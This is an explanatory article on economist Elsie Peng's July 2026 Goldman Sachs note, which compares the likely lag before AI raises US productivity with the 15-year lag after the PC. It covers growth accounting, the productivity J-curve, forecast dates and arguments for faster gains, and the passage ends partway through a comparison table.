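# Will AI's productivity gains take as long as the computer's? The Goldman Sachs comparison of July 2026

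## What productivity measures and why computers were a puzzle

In July 2026 Elsie Peng, an economist at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, wrote in a research note that US productivity growth sped up only about 15 years after the personal computer (PC) went on sale in 1981. She expects artificial intelligence (AI) to raise productivity growth meaningfully over the next decade, but warns that these gains too may be slow to appear in national statistics. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*, read the note as a warning to investors, who may have priced in a payoff that is still years away.

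### Output per hour and where it comes from

Labor productivity is output per hour worked. The standard US figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' quarterly release, *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The Bureau divides an index of inflation-adjusted output by an index of the hours worked by everyone in the sector, including the self-employed and unpaid family members. The most quoted version covers nonfarm businesses, which account for about 76% of gross domestic product (GDP). It excludes farms, government, nonprofit institutions and households, so a public school or federal agency that works faster with AI does not directly change it.

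Growth in output per hour is roughly the growth in output minus the growth in hours. In an example from Sprague (2021), *The U.S. productivity slowdown*, output rises by 3% and hours rise by 2%, so output per hour grows by about 1%.

An hour of work can yield more for two reasons. One is *capital deepening*, a rise in the equipment, software and other capital available per hour worked, as when a warehouse buys forklifts for its workers. The other is a rise in *total factor productivity* (TFP), which is output relative to all measured inputs of labor and capital combined. TFP rises if the warehouse moves more pallets with the same staff and forklifts because someone has worked out a better layout.

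A short piece of algebra, known as growth accounting, separates the two. Write output as Y = A × K^α × H^(1−α), where K is capital, H is hours worked, A is TFP, and α is capital's share of income, the part of the proceeds that goes to the owners of capital and not to workers. Dividing both sides by H gives Y/H = A × (K/H)^α, and in growth rates that becomes

growth of output per hour = α × growth of capital per hour + growth of TFP.

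Suppose α is 0.4, capital per hour grows by 2.5% a year and TFP grows by 1%. Capital deepening then contributes 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 percentage point (the unit for differences between growth rates), TFP contributes another, and output per hour grows by 2% a year. If firms buy enough capital to double the growth of capital per hour to 5%, output per hour grows by 3% a year, although TFP growth is still 1%. The share of 0.4 is realistic. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), capital per hour rose by 2.7% in 2024 and accounted for 1.1 points of that year's growth in output per hour.

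The official accounts have one more term, labor composition, for changes in the skills and experience of the workforce. Sprague puts it at 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points a year throughout the period since the Second World War, so leaving it out of the formula makes little difference.

TFP is less certain than the algebra suggests, because nobody observes it directly. Statisticians measure output, capital and labor, and TFP growth is the output growth that remains after they account for the inputs. Sprague compares it to dark matter, whose influence cosmologists can measure without knowing what it consists of. TFP reflects new technology, better management and the shift of business from weak firms to strong ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Productivity Growth* (2025) warns that any error in measuring capital or labor also becomes an error in TFP.

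One likely source of such errors is *intangible investment*, spending on lasting, non-physical assets such as software, data, training and redesigned work. The Bureau's measure of capital includes software, research and development, and artistic originals such as films and books, but it has no category for staff training or for the months a company spends rebuilding its workflows around a new system.

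### What counts as showing up in the data

When economists say that a technology has shown up in the productivity data, they mean that productivity growth has risen and stayed higher for years. A single good quarter is weak evidence of this, because quarterly growth varies widely and estimates get revised. Nonfarm business productivity grew at an annual rate of 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.6% in the fourth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put growth in the first quarter of 2026 at 0.3%, then revised it to 0.8%.

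Growth figures for whole years can mislead as well. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor productivity growth* series, the highest growth between 2006 and 2018 was in 2009 and 2010, at 3.6% and 3.4%, before it fell to zero in 2011. No technology came and went in those years that would explain the change. In their article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, Çakır Melek and Gallin cite research that attributes the high growth to the recession of 2008–09, when firms laid off so many people that hours fell more than output. Recessions can also lower productivity growth if firms keep staff who have too little to do.

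A rough calculation shows how long this noise can hide a lasting change in the headline series. The annual growth rates from 2006 to 2018 have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. If each year's deviation is independent of the last, and the old average is known exactly, an average over *n* years has a standard error of 1.1/√*n* points. A lasting rise of 0.6 points, roughly the peak effect that Peng estimates for computers, would then take about 13 years to reach twice its standard error. Economists can do better by comparing industries, or by correcting for how hard firms are working their people and machines.

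Estimates of past productivity growth also get revised. *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* (2026), a FRED Blog post from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, compares three official estimates of average annual productivity growth between 1989 and 1995. The estimate was 0.89% in September 1996, 1.40% in February 2000 and 1.51% in June 2026. The increase by 2000 was partly because the national accounts had begun in 1999 to treat software as investment. The total revision, 0.6 percentage points, is as large as the effect in question.

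Even with revised figures, a turning point in productivity growth is hard to recognize soon after it happens. In the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster tested this with a statistical model that estimates the probability that the economy is in a high-growth period for productivity. Given data up to 2025, the model places the mid-1990s and early 2000s in such a period. When they used only the data up to 1997, the probabilities were rising but still well short of certainty, and an economist working in 1997 would have had poorer, unrevised numbers.

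Nonfarm business productivity grew 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, 0.6 percentage points below its average of 2.1% since 1947. That difference adds up. If an hour of work yields $100 of output today, in ten years it would yield $116 at the slower rate and $123 at the faster one, about 6% more. The gap widens with time and with the difference in rates. Çakır Melek and Gallin compare the average rate of 1973–95 with that of 1995–99, which was 1.4 points higher. Over 20 years, the slower rate raises output per hour by a third and the faster one by three-quarters.

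If growth fell back to 1.5% after those ten years, the extra 6% would remain. A technology can therefore make a country permanently richer while raising its growth rate only temporarily. In a paper on generative AI covered by Fortune (2025), Martin Baily and three co-authors gave the example of the light bulb, which raised growth while it was spreading, an effect that faded once everyone had one. A *general-purpose technology*, such as electricity or the computer, is more likely to keep growth high for longer, because it spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions.

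### The computer age and the statistics

By the mid-1980s, many people took it for granted that computers were transforming production. Stephen Cohen and John Zysman, in a book on American manufacturing, wrote that they believed programmable automation had revolutionized the factory, but that they did not need to show any break in the pattern of productivity growth. Robert Solow, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called that a cop-out in *We'd Better Watch Out* (Solow, 1987), his review of the book for the New York Times that July. He pointed out that everyone felt a technological revolution had taken place, yet productivity growth had slowed everywhere, even in Japan. Economists still quote his next sentence: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics."

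The US record supports him. The first three rows below come from *Pro-Productivity Policies for the US Economy* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025), which used Bureau of Labor Statistics data to split the growth of output per hour in the business sector into its sources. The last row comes from the Bureau's *Contributions to labor productivity growth* and covers private nonfarm business, a slightly narrower sector. Figures are annual averages, in percent for output per hour and in percentage points for the contributions. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

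| Period | Output per hour | TFP | Capital deepening | Labor composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–73 | 3.34 | 2.16 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| 1973–95 | 1.55 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| 1995–2004 | 3.26 | 1.65 | 1.32 | 0.26 |
| 2005–18 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Productivity growth more than halved after 1973, and TFP accounts for over nine-tenths of the drop. Businesses kept adding equipment at nearly the old pace but got much less additional output from it. Economists have blamed oil prices, regulation, weaker research spending and the exhaustion of earlier inventions, but Baily and colleagues report that no consensus has emerged. PCs can hardly have caused the slowdown, since it began eight years before 1981. Solow's readers were puzzled that so much new technology had failed to end it.

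"Failed" is a little strong. The Bureau's table also has a break at 1981, and it shows productivity growth rising somewhat in the PC's first years on the market, from 1.1% a year in 1973–81 to 1.7% in 1981–97. TFP growth rose from zero to 0.7%. But the earlier period is a weak baseline because it included two oil shocks, and the later one includes the first year or two of the boom that followed. Growth in both periods was well below the 3% a year of 1960–73.

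The boom began in the mid-1990s. Output per hour in nonfarm business grew by 1.1% in 1995, 2.1% in 1996, 3.1% in 1998 and 4.3% in 2002. Average growth from 1995 to 2004 was almost back to its pre-1973 rate, though the sources of growth were different. About two-thirds of the acceleration came from TFP and nearly a third from capital deepening, as businesses bought computers and network equipment. Solow revised his 1987 opinion, saying in an interview that the New York Times printed in March 2000, "You can now see computers in the productivity statistics."

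Productivity growth fell back after 2004 to about its old slow rate. Sprague attributes 65% of the slowdown to TFP and 34% to capital deepening, much the same proportions as in the earlier speedup. He estimates the cumulative lost output since 2005 at $10.9 trillion, or $95,000 per worker, and says that economists still cannot fully explain the slowdown. On this record the computer looks rather like the light bulb. Output per hour grew quickly for about nine years, then returned to slow growth from a higher level.

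Economists disagree about whether the long wait before the burst was ever a paradox. Triplett (1999) opened *The Solow Productivity Paradox* with that question. One position he examined was that computers had not been "everywhere" in any sense that matters to an economist, because they made up a small share of the country's capital. The boom seemed to settle the puzzle, but it returned when productivity growth was slow again and machine learning was advancing quickly. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson called this a "redux" of Solow's paradox, since transformative technologies were again easy to see but missing from the statistics. They thought it was consistent to be hopeful about the technology and disappointed by the figures, because an economy in the middle of restructuring should be expected to give grounds for both.

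## What the Goldman note found and forecast

Peng wrote for Goldman's clients, so outsiders must rely on press accounts of her note. The main one in English is Lichtenberg's, in Fortune. Zhao Ying (赵颖) gave a fuller summary, *从创新到生产力爆发的“时滞”*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, with several estimates and arguments that Lichtenberg left out. The figures that appear in both accounts match.

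Experiments and company-level studies already show that AI makes some work faster, and Peng asks when such gains will be widespread enough to raise national productivity growth. To answer this, she looks at information and communications technology (ICT), meaning computers, software, networks and telecom equipment. ICT investment began to rise in most industries soon after the PC's launch, but productivity growth didn't pick up until 15 years after the launch. This delay between a technology's commercial launch and faster productivity growth in the whole economy is the *commercialization lag*. *What the booms in electricity and internet show about AI*, by her Goldman Sachs colleagues Dominic Wilson and Vickie Chang, uses similar dates, placing the ICT productivity boom in 1996–2005.

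### The industry panel

The national figures contain only one computer revolution, and much else happened in the US economy between 1981 and 1996. Peng therefore used a panel, a dataset that follows many industries over many years. Industries raised their ICT spending at different times and by different amounts, with professional services, wholesale trade, transportation and finance among the early ones. An economist can compare them to estimate how an industry's productivity growth changes in the years after it invests more. The comparison should largely remove the effects of events that hit every industry at once, such as a recession.

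Peng measures ICT investment as a share of the capital stock. Suppose an industry with $100 billion of capital raises its yearly ICT investment from $3 billion to $4 billion, or from 3% to 4% of its capital. She estimates that its measured productivity growth is then slightly lower for about four years. Lichtenberg describes the effect as flat for the next four. It becomes clearly positive around year 8 and peaks near year 12, at about 0.6 percentage points. If the industry's productivity would otherwise have grown by 1.5% that year, it grows by 2.1%. The time from an industry's investment in a technology to a measurable gain in that industry, here about eight years, is the *investment lag*. Economists call this dip and later rise the *productivity J-curve*.

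The 0.6 points apply to each percentage point of extra ICT investment, so an industry that invested very little would have seen almost no gain. They don't measure the effect of computers on the US economy as a whole, and they aren't a forecast for AI. To make a forecast from them, Peng would need to know how much AI will raise investment as a share of the capital stock, and whether a dollar of AI hardware raises productivity as much as a dollar of ICT hardware did.

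Productivity gains took 15 years to appear nationally, compared with eight in an industry, because firms kept buying computers after 1981. Their spending rose through the 1980s and 1990s, and each year's spending took eight years to produce a clear gain. Investment from 1984 would have reached its peak effect around 1996, when investment from 1988 was only beginning to show a clear gain. Meanwhile, the drag from new systems offset part of the gain from older ones.

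The panel may overstate ICT's effect, because the industries that invested most in it may also have had better managers or faster-growing markets, in which case some of their later gains would have come anyway. Neither press account makes clear whether Peng measured productivity as output per hour, which extra equipment alone can raise, or as TFP. Neither gives a margin of error, so years 8 and 12 are best taken as approximate.

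### Three causes of the delay

Peng attributes the slow productivity gains partly to the price of semiconductors and telecom equipment, which stayed high through the 1980s. Prices fell substantially in the 1990s, when more chipmakers entered the market and regulators opened telecoms to competition. Zhao singles out the Telecommunications Act of 1996. That law passed just as productivity growth was picking up, so it can help explain why the boom continued but is unlikely to have started it.

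Another cause was network effects, which make a technology more valuable to each user as more people adopt it. An email account is of little use if few customers or suppliers have one. In the United States, adoption of the internet and mobile phones passed the critical point in the second half of the 1990s.

The third cause is the intangible investment that firms needed to make proper use of computers. Peng estimates it at $1.70 or more for each dollar of ICT hardware. About two-thirds of that, or $1.13, went into software and databases. The remaining $0.57 or so was *reorganization investment*, spending on changing workflows, jobs and skills.

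According to Lichtenberg, this spending on reorganization began to grow rapidly only in the mid-1990s, about a decade after PCs reached people's desks. He calls it the biggest of the three bottlenecks.

The dates alone can't show that reorganization set off the boom, because component prices fell, the internet spread and firms reorganized within a few years of one another. A comparison across industries is more informative, because every industry could buy the same chips at roughly the same prices. Lichtenberg reports that the industries that eventually gained most from ICT were those that invested most heavily in redesigning work, not the earliest adopters or the biggest buyers of hardware. This is the best evidence in the note for treating reorganization as the main cause, although cause and effect could also run the other way, since industries already benefiting from computers had more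 reason to redesign work around them.

If expensive components were the main obstacle to the computer's productivity gains, a technology that gets cheap quickly should raise productivity quickly. If the main obstacle was the need to reorganize, cheap AI will not help much until firms have changed how they work.

### AI compared with ICT

Peng sees reasons for AI to move faster than ICT did. The price of using AI models has fallen much faster than PC prices did. Some US developers of leading models have recently raised their list prices to widen their margins, but she thinks competition and cheaper computing power will limit further increases. She expects the price per token (the small unit of text by which developers charge) to become more stable overall. Much of AI's cost advantage therefore comes from past price cuts.

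AI also depends less on network effects. A law firm can use it to review contracts even if no other firm does. Zhao reports that AI could therefore show up in the productivity data sooner than ICT did.

AI-related hardware is also growing faster as a share of the total capital stock than ICT did during its build-out. On the J-curve, this heavier investment should bring a larger productivity gain in the end, but also a larger drag in the first few years.

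Reorganization seems to be going more slowly for AI than it did for ICT. Peng measures it by the share of employee pay that goes to people engaged in reorganizing work, and that share is rising less quickly. The result depends heavily on which years of the ICT era she used for the comparison. Lichtenberg writes that AI reorganization is slower than ICT reorganization was in the 1990s, but he also says that ICT reorganization was most intense then. The PC was well over ten years old by that time, while ChatGPT had been out for less than four years when Peng wrote. The mid-1980s, when firms were doing little reorganizing, would be a fairer comparison, and AI might look better against it.

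Official figures may also miss some of firms' investment in AI. In May 2026, two months before Peng's note, Goldman economists told clients that spending on software and reorganized workflows was growing alongside spending on data centers and was about as large. According to Semafor's *AI spending likely higher than suggested, analysts say*, they also said that companies usually record such spending as a cost rather than an investment, which hides productivity gains.

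Even if firms spent as much on intangibles as on hardware, they would fall short of the ratio that Peng estimates for ICT. Goldman Sachs expects US investment in AI to reach just under $600 billion in 2026. If all of it were hardware and each dollar needed $1.70 of intangible investment, firms would have to spend about $1 trillion on intangibles, compared with the roughly $280 billion that an Atlanta Fed survey cited by Peng implies for 2026. This comparison is crude because firms don't have to reorganize in the year the hardware is built, and many rent AI from a few large data-center owners, whereas in the 1980s they bought their own computers. A dollar of AI hardware might need less reorganization than a dollar of ICT did, or it might need more, since one data center serves so many firms.

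Peng thinks AI may take less time than ICT did to raise productivity, but that businesses will still need to reorganize. Neither press account reports her giving a date for the gains.

### Where to look first

Productivity growth for the whole country is a poor place to look for early effects, so Peng ranks industries by how likely they are to show them. She combines four indicators:

- how much the industry already relies on information technology
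- how many of its firms have adopted AI
- how exposed its work is to AI, meaning how much of it AI could automate or assist
- how intensively it has reorganized work since 2022

Zhao gives the average scores of the top six industries.

| Industry | Average score |
|---|---|
| Information and data processing | 1.97 |
| Professional services | 1.48 |
| Film and sound | 1.21 |
| Insurance | 1.09 |
| Credit intermediation (mainly banks and other lenders) | 0.98 |
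| Computer and electronics manufacturing | 0.97 |

The scores appear to be standardized, with zero for the average industry and one for a standard deviation above it, though Zhao does not specify the scale. The broader sectors to watch are information, professional services, insurance and finance. This is largely unsurprising. In Goldman Sachs' 2024 interview *AI is showing very positive signs of boosting GDP*, Joseph Briggs, who co-leads the firm's global economics team, had already named information services, finance and insurance, and film and sound as the leading adopters.

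Peng warns that productivity in the listed industries has grown faster than elsewhere for decades, so AI may not be the reason if they stay ahead. She would count their growth as evidence of an AI effect only if they beat their own past trends. For example, if an industry's output per hour grew by 3% a year before 2022, another year of 3% growth would not be evidence of an AI effect, even if productivity in the rest of the economy grew by only 1.5%, but several years of 4% growth would call for an explanation.

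The ranking is in some tension with her findings on ICT. Only the fourth indicator measures reorganization, the factor that best distinguished the industries that gained from computers. The other three give higher scores to industries that are already digital, adopt early and have many suitable tasks. But early adopters of ICT did not gain the most, and an industry could score well on those three indicators while having changed little about how it works. The ranking is more useful for choosing which industries to examine than for predicting which will gain most.

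Peng thinks it could be years before AI's productivity gains are confirmed in the official data, even if firms are already benefiting. Statistical agencies publish productivity data for individual industries later than the national figures, and a few years of faster growth may be noise.

### The dates 2030 and 2034

Lichtenberg's coverage gives his own dates for AI's productivity gains. He treats ChatGPT's launch in 2022 as the equivalent of the PC's debut in 1981, then adds the panel's 8 and 12 years. This puts the payoff around 2030 at the earliest and its peak around 2034.

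The calculation counts the 15 years from a product launch but the panel's 8 and 12 years from an increase in investment. For the PC, the same method would predict clear gains in 1989 and a peak in 1993. Productivity growth actually averaged only about 1.5% a year between 1989 and 1995, and the boom came afterwards.

AI investment was still small when ChatGPT appeared. Briggs and his colleague Devesh Kodnani described it as a very low share of GDP in Goldman Sachs' 2023 *AI investment forecast to approach $200 billion globally by 2025*. But Semafor puts spending on data centers and other infrastructure at $400 billion in 2025 and probably $700 billion in 2026. Counting from 2024 or 2025 is therefore closer to what Peng measured, and it makes the dates two or three years later.

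| Count starts in | Clear gain (8 years) | Peak (12 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, ChatGPT's launch | 2030 | 2034 |
| 2024 | 2032 | 2036 |
| 2025 | 2033 | 2037 |

Even the later rows show only when one year's investment would pay off in the industries that made it, not when national productivity growth would speed up. The only guide to that in the ICT record is the 15-year commercialization lag, which would put the speedup at about 2037 if AI repeated it exactly.

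Peng's forecast implies a shorter wait for AI's productivity gains than the 15 years the PC took. In July 2026 she wrote that AI would raise productivity growth meaningfully over the next decade, that is, by the middle of 2036. A 15-year wait from ChatGPT's launch would end later. She also gives reasons why AI might be quicker than the PC. *高盛警示：AI生产力爆发或需等待15年 投资者别太乐观* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 中财网, misses this in its headline, which presents a possible 15-year wait for the AI boom as Goldman's warning.

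Lichtenberg also adds pessimistic points that are not in Peng's note. He cites surveys in which workers admit to avoiding or undermining their employers' AI tools, and suggests that such resistance could make even 8 to 12 years optimistic. He also says there is "no obvious reason" to expect reorganization to go faster this time. His article covers AI's lead in hardware but omits Peng's points about falling prices and weaker network effects, so a reader who knows the note only from Fortune will think it more pessimistic than it is.

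Whichever start date one picks, the panel's timing implies that investment made in 2024 and 2025 should hold down measured productivity growth until 2028 or 2029. Weak figures over the next few years would therefore fit Peng's view and the view that AI does little for productivity equally well. Strong figures would be more informative, since they would suggest either that AI is raising productivity sooner than ICT did or that something else is raising it.

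### Goldman's 2023 forecast

In March 2023, long before Peng wrote, Goldman's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, estimated with Briggs and other colleagues that generative AI could eventually raise annual global GDP by 7%. They expected it to add about 1.5 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth for a decade. Hatzius was still quoting that figure in March 2026, in Goldman Sachs Asset Management's *The Five-Minute Brief* (2026).

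In Goldman Sachs's public summary, Briggs and Kodnani base the estimate on the finding that AI could automate about 25% of work tasks in advanced economies. Automating them would save labor costs and free up workers' time, some of which would go into new tasks. They assume that widespread adoption takes ten years.

The annual effect depends heavily on that assumption. In the slide deck *The Economic Potential of Generative AI*, Briggs (2023) estimates an effect of 1.5 points a year if adoption takes 10 years, 0.7 if it takes 20 and 0.5 if it takes 30. The total is about 14 or 15 points in each case, so slower adoption spreads roughly the same gain over a longer period. AI's capability matters at least as much. The estimates range from 0.3 points a year if AI is much less capable than in the baseline to 2.9 if it is much more capable.

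Goldman Sachs raised its forecast for annual US GDP growth by just 0.4 points by 2034, rather than the full 1.5 points. Briggs and Kodnani gave two reasons. Goldman's forecasts already allowed for technological progress, much of which had come from ICT investment in recent decades, so adding AI's full effect would count some progress twice. They also thought that underlying productivity growth was slowing and that AI would partly offset the slowdown. People who compare the 1.5 points with actual growth rates often overlook the difference between AI's full effect and its addition to the forecast.

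The 2023 forecast already included a delay. Briggs and Kodnani noted that the productivity booms from the electric motor and the PC came more than a decade after the original inventions, once about half of the affected businesses had adopted them. They expected AI to have a measurable effect on US GDP from 2027 and on other economies from 2028, with the effect starting small. Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman Lifts US, Global Long-Term Growth Forecasts on AI Boost* (2023) reports that AI would add 0.1 points to euro-area growth in 2028 and 0.3 by 2034. In his 2024 interview, Briggs said that Goldman's forecasts assumed no boost before 2027. About 5% of companies were using generative AI in regular production at the time.

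The 0.6 points in Peng's note cannot confirm or contradict the size of that forecast. They are an industry's response to one extra point of ICT investment, while the 1.5 points are the whole economy's response to AI.

If AI followed the ICT pattern exactly, the investment of 2024 and 2025 would still be lowering measured productivity in 2027, when Goldman expected the first measurable benefit. The ICT comparison and the forecast can both be right only if AI runs ahead of ICT, as Peng thinks it may, or if "measurable" means an effect large enough to enter a forecast but too small to stand out in the data. A first-year boost of about 0.1 points, like the one forecast for the euro area, would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation in the US figures. Hatzius has not suggested that a surge is close. *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (2026), a September discussion between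 him and his Goldman Sachs colleague Sharmin Mossavar-Rahmani, puts AI's current net contribution to measured US GDP growth at about 0.1 points.

The note is most relevant to the ten-year adoption period. Peng's account of ICT gives a reason to doubt that adoption will be that fast, because rebuilding a company around AI takes longer than buying it. Under Goldman's scenarios, if reorganization stretched adoption to 20 years, the yearly gain would fall by more than half, to 0.7 points.

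## The case that AI's gains will come sooner

The best-known argument for a shorter wait comes from Andrew McAfee, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who was then a visiting fellow at Google. In *Generally Faster*, McAfee (2024) predicted that generative AI's effects on the economy would start to be felt this decade. He contrasted it with the electric motor, which was patented in 1837 but did little for factory productivity until the 1920s. Other economists have since added arguments about the timing of investment, the kind of technology AI is, and AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Nobody makes all of these arguments, and some of the people who make one or more of them expect a long wait.

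### Less to build at the user's end

Electricity needed power stations and transmission lines before factories could use it. People can use generative AI over the internet on devices they already own, so McAfee expects new systems to reach users about as quickly as a web page does. He also thinks firms will connect AI to their other software faster than in earlier decades, because modern programs have standard interfaces. People can instruct it in ordinary language, so they need little training to start. In 1985, a firm that wanted computers had to buy the machines, wire the office and teach staff each program. Now other companies build the data centers, and a firm that already has laptops and rented cloud computing can start using AI the same day.

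McAfee's best evidence was that gains had already appeared in particular jobs. Call-center staff with an AI assistant resolved 14% more issues per hour, and the improvement began within a month.

The previous wave of AI had most of these advantages too, and it still spread slowly. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) reports that Amazon was using machine learning to forecast demand by 2009 and Google in search by 2011, but that it began to spread among other firms only around 2018. The paper cites the economist Timothy Bresnahan, who found that the early adopters were mostly companies that had been digital from the start and so had little to reorganize.

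The equipment already in place can also be an obstacle. In *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (2026), Rothschild, Hofman and their Microsoft Research colleagues point out that most business systems assume a person who reads screens and fills in forms. Many firms' data are too messy for software to act on without supervision. The existing equipment therefore saves firms much of the cost of new equipment and networks, which Peng blames for part of the computer's delay, but they still have to reorganize.

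### From investment to harvest

Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist who developed the productivity J-curve with Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, thinks the wait for AI's productivity gains may already be ending. In a February 2026 *Financial Times* article, he wrote that the United States was "transitioning out of this investment phase into a harvest phase" (quoted in Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*).

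On the J-curve, measured productivity first falls as firms put hours into training and redesigning work. It rises in the harvest phase, when firms spend fewer hours on these investments and get more from the ones they have already made.

Brynjolfsson took revised job figures as a sign that this turn had come. US employers added 181,000 jobs in 2025, not the 584,000 first estimated, while output kept growing at a healthy rate. If fewer people produced that output, productivity must have risen faster than previously thought, by about 2.7% on his estimate. He also described a small group of "power users" who use agents to automate whole streams of work and finish in hours what used to take weeks. But he cautioned that it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm a trend. He also has a commercial interest in the question, because he co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps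 businesses adopt AI, with McAfee and Rock.

His co-authors are less sure that generative AI has reached this stage. Syverson, in a 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, wrote that it is too early to place AI very precisely on the curve. In their joint work on earlier technologies, the period in which statistics understate productivity could last well over a decade. Syverson also noted that US productivity growth picked up in mid-2022, when AI investment was still small, so AI was probably not the only initial cause.

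Rock's view is harder to reconcile with a short delay. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* (McAfee, 2026), a blog post supporting Brynjolfsson, reports Rock as saying that the AI now affecting the statistics is probably the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is too new to show up in them. If so, the gains are arriving roughly on Peng's schedule. With her eight-year investment lag, a firm that invested in machine learning between 2016 and 2018 would see a clear gain between 2024 and 2026. Brynjolfsson could then be right that a harvest has begun, even if the gains from generative AI are still years away. Spending on generative AI is still climbing steeply, which suggests that its investment phase has not ended.

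### A technology that helps people invent

Baily and his co-authors ask whether generative AI is more like the light bulb or a general-purpose technology. They test it for the three marks of a general-purpose technology: diffusion across industries, core innovation in the technology itself, and knock-on innovation, including new products, processes and ways of organizing work. They count core innovation only if users get more from the same inputs.

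They find the evidence clearest for core innovation. Through 2024, better algorithms halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months. They also find a good deal of knock-on innovation, including chat interfaces, robot controls and agents. Diffusion was the weakest point in mid-2025, since few firms other than large corporations had adopted generative AI.

An *invention of a method of invention* is something that makes research more productive, as the microscope did. Baily and colleagues find that AI has brought some improvements in how researchers make observations, analyze data, communicate and organize their work. For example, it can fill in the missing parts of a telescope image or simulate a drug trial. Scientists also use AI heavily. They make up 0.9% of US employment but accounted for an estimated 6.4% of requests to Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

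Direct evidence that AI made research more efficient was more limited. Early drafts of the paper cited a study in which AI greatly sped up the discovery of new materials, but later drafts dropped it after its credibility came into question. AI has become far more capable at research since then, so the paper's 2025 evidence probably understates AI's contribution.

This paper could support the case for a shorter delay, because a technology that speeds up research might also speed up the further inventions it needs to become useful. Baily and his co-authors don't draw that conclusion. They call the effect of a general-purpose technology "inherently slow", because it depends on complementary investment. Engineers had the transistor and the basics of computer design by the end of the 1940s, and the productivity surge came some fifty years later. Research also takes time to raise output per hour,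 since firms have many decisions to make after a discovery.

Their tables list the computer among the general-purpose technologies and the IBM PC of 1981 among the inventions of methods of invention. The PC belonged in both categories, yet productivity growth took 15 years to pick up. Passing the tests is a reason to expect large and lasting gains, but it is little help in predicting when they will start. In a 2026 update, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues still expected a noteworthy gain but called it an open question whether firms would make the necessary organizational changes.

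### Agents that do part of the reorganizing

If reorganization is the slow part, AI could shorten the delay by doing some of the reorganizing. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), by a team from OpenAI and three US universities, compares agents with the electric motor. A factory owner had to rebuild the plant to get the most out of electric power, whereas an office team can try a new way of working in software at little cost and drop it if it fails. The researchers suggest that such experiments "may allow new production methods to diffuse more quickly" than in earlier transitions.

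The data come from Codex, OpenAI's agent for software and other office work. In December 2025, 2.1% of the individual users sampled gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person an estimated eight hours or more, according to an automated measure. By May 2026 the share was 25.6%. Users were also saving their working methods as "skills", which are instructions that an agent can reuse. For example, a team can write down how it prepares its monthly report so that any colleague's agent can produce the next one. The share of weekly users who used a skill rose from 5.4% at the start of March 2026 to 26.6% in mid-June.

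The fastest change was at OpenAI. In January 2026, its legal and recruiting staff hardly used Codex. By early April, Codex produced about 20% of their AI output, measured in tokens, and within another month about 75%. These departments changed their main way of using AI in four months, much faster than most firms moved with computers.

Peng estimates that each dollar of ICT hardware came with $1.70 of intangible investment. About $1.13 of that was for software and databases, which agents can already help to build. If agents halved that cost, the total would fall to about $1.14. Half of the new total would be the remaining $0.57 for reorganization, which Peng found to matter most.

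Few workplaces, if any, are also as favorable to agents as OpenAI. Its staff have no limits on use, plenty of training and colleagues who build the product. In outside organizations, the average legal user produced only 1.9% of their AI output with Codex. Johnston and colleagues conclude that capability alone does not determine adoption, because if it did, people would use the same model in much the same way everywhere. Tokens also don't measure finished work. The median employee in OpenAI's legal roles generated 13 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, but surely did not complete 13 times as much legal work.

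Rothschild and colleagues think that "the more binding constraints are institutional rather than technical". AI can speed up a draft, but someone still has to approve it. Firms will not let an agent sign contracts or move money until they know who is liable for its mistakes and can check what it did. Managers also have revenue targets to meet this year, so it is safer for them to speed up an existing process than to replace it.

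Suppose a contract takes ten hours of staff time, four for drafting and six for negotiation, checking and approval. An agent that makes drafting ten times faster cuts the total to 6.4 hours, which raises output per hour by 56%. Doubling the agent's speed after that saves only another 12 minutes. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply this logic to the whole economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), where the slow tasks are "weak links" that limit the growth from automation.

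Retraining may not get faster either. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (2026), a research review by the economist Alex Imas, describes an experiment in which 52 software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI help did not finish significantly faster, and they scored 50% on a later test, compared with 67% for the others. People who rely on AI to get through a task may learn less of what they need to supervise the AI.

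Imas accepts that slow tasks delay the gains, but expects reorganization, training and better tools to bring them "sooner than later". Agents can also take over some of the neighboring tasks, such as checking a contract against company policy, and so shrink the six hours as well as the four. Competition may also push firms to reorganize. Rothschild and colleagues expect a newcomer with no old systems to show at some point what a rebuilt business can do, after which established firms will have to follow quickly.

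The argument about agents is the strongest one for a shorter delay, because it addresses the time firms took to reorganize work around computers, which cheap and easily available AI doesn't shorten by itself. So far there is evidence that agents cut the cost of building and trying out new workflows, but not that ordinary firms approve, insure and staff those workflows any faster.

### What would have to happen by 2029

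These arguments imply a different course for 2027–29 than Peng's ICT estimates do, though their proponents have rarely described it in detail. The right-hand column below assumes that AI follows ICT's timing exactly, which is slower than Peng thinks likely.

| | If the gains come sooner | If AI keeps to ICT's timing |
|---|---|---|
| National productivity growth | Stays high while AI investment is still rising | AI investment from 2024 and 2025 holds it down until 2028 or 2029 |
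| Industries that invested heavily in 2024 and 2025 | Beat their own past trends by 2029 | Show a clear gain only in 2032 or 2033 |
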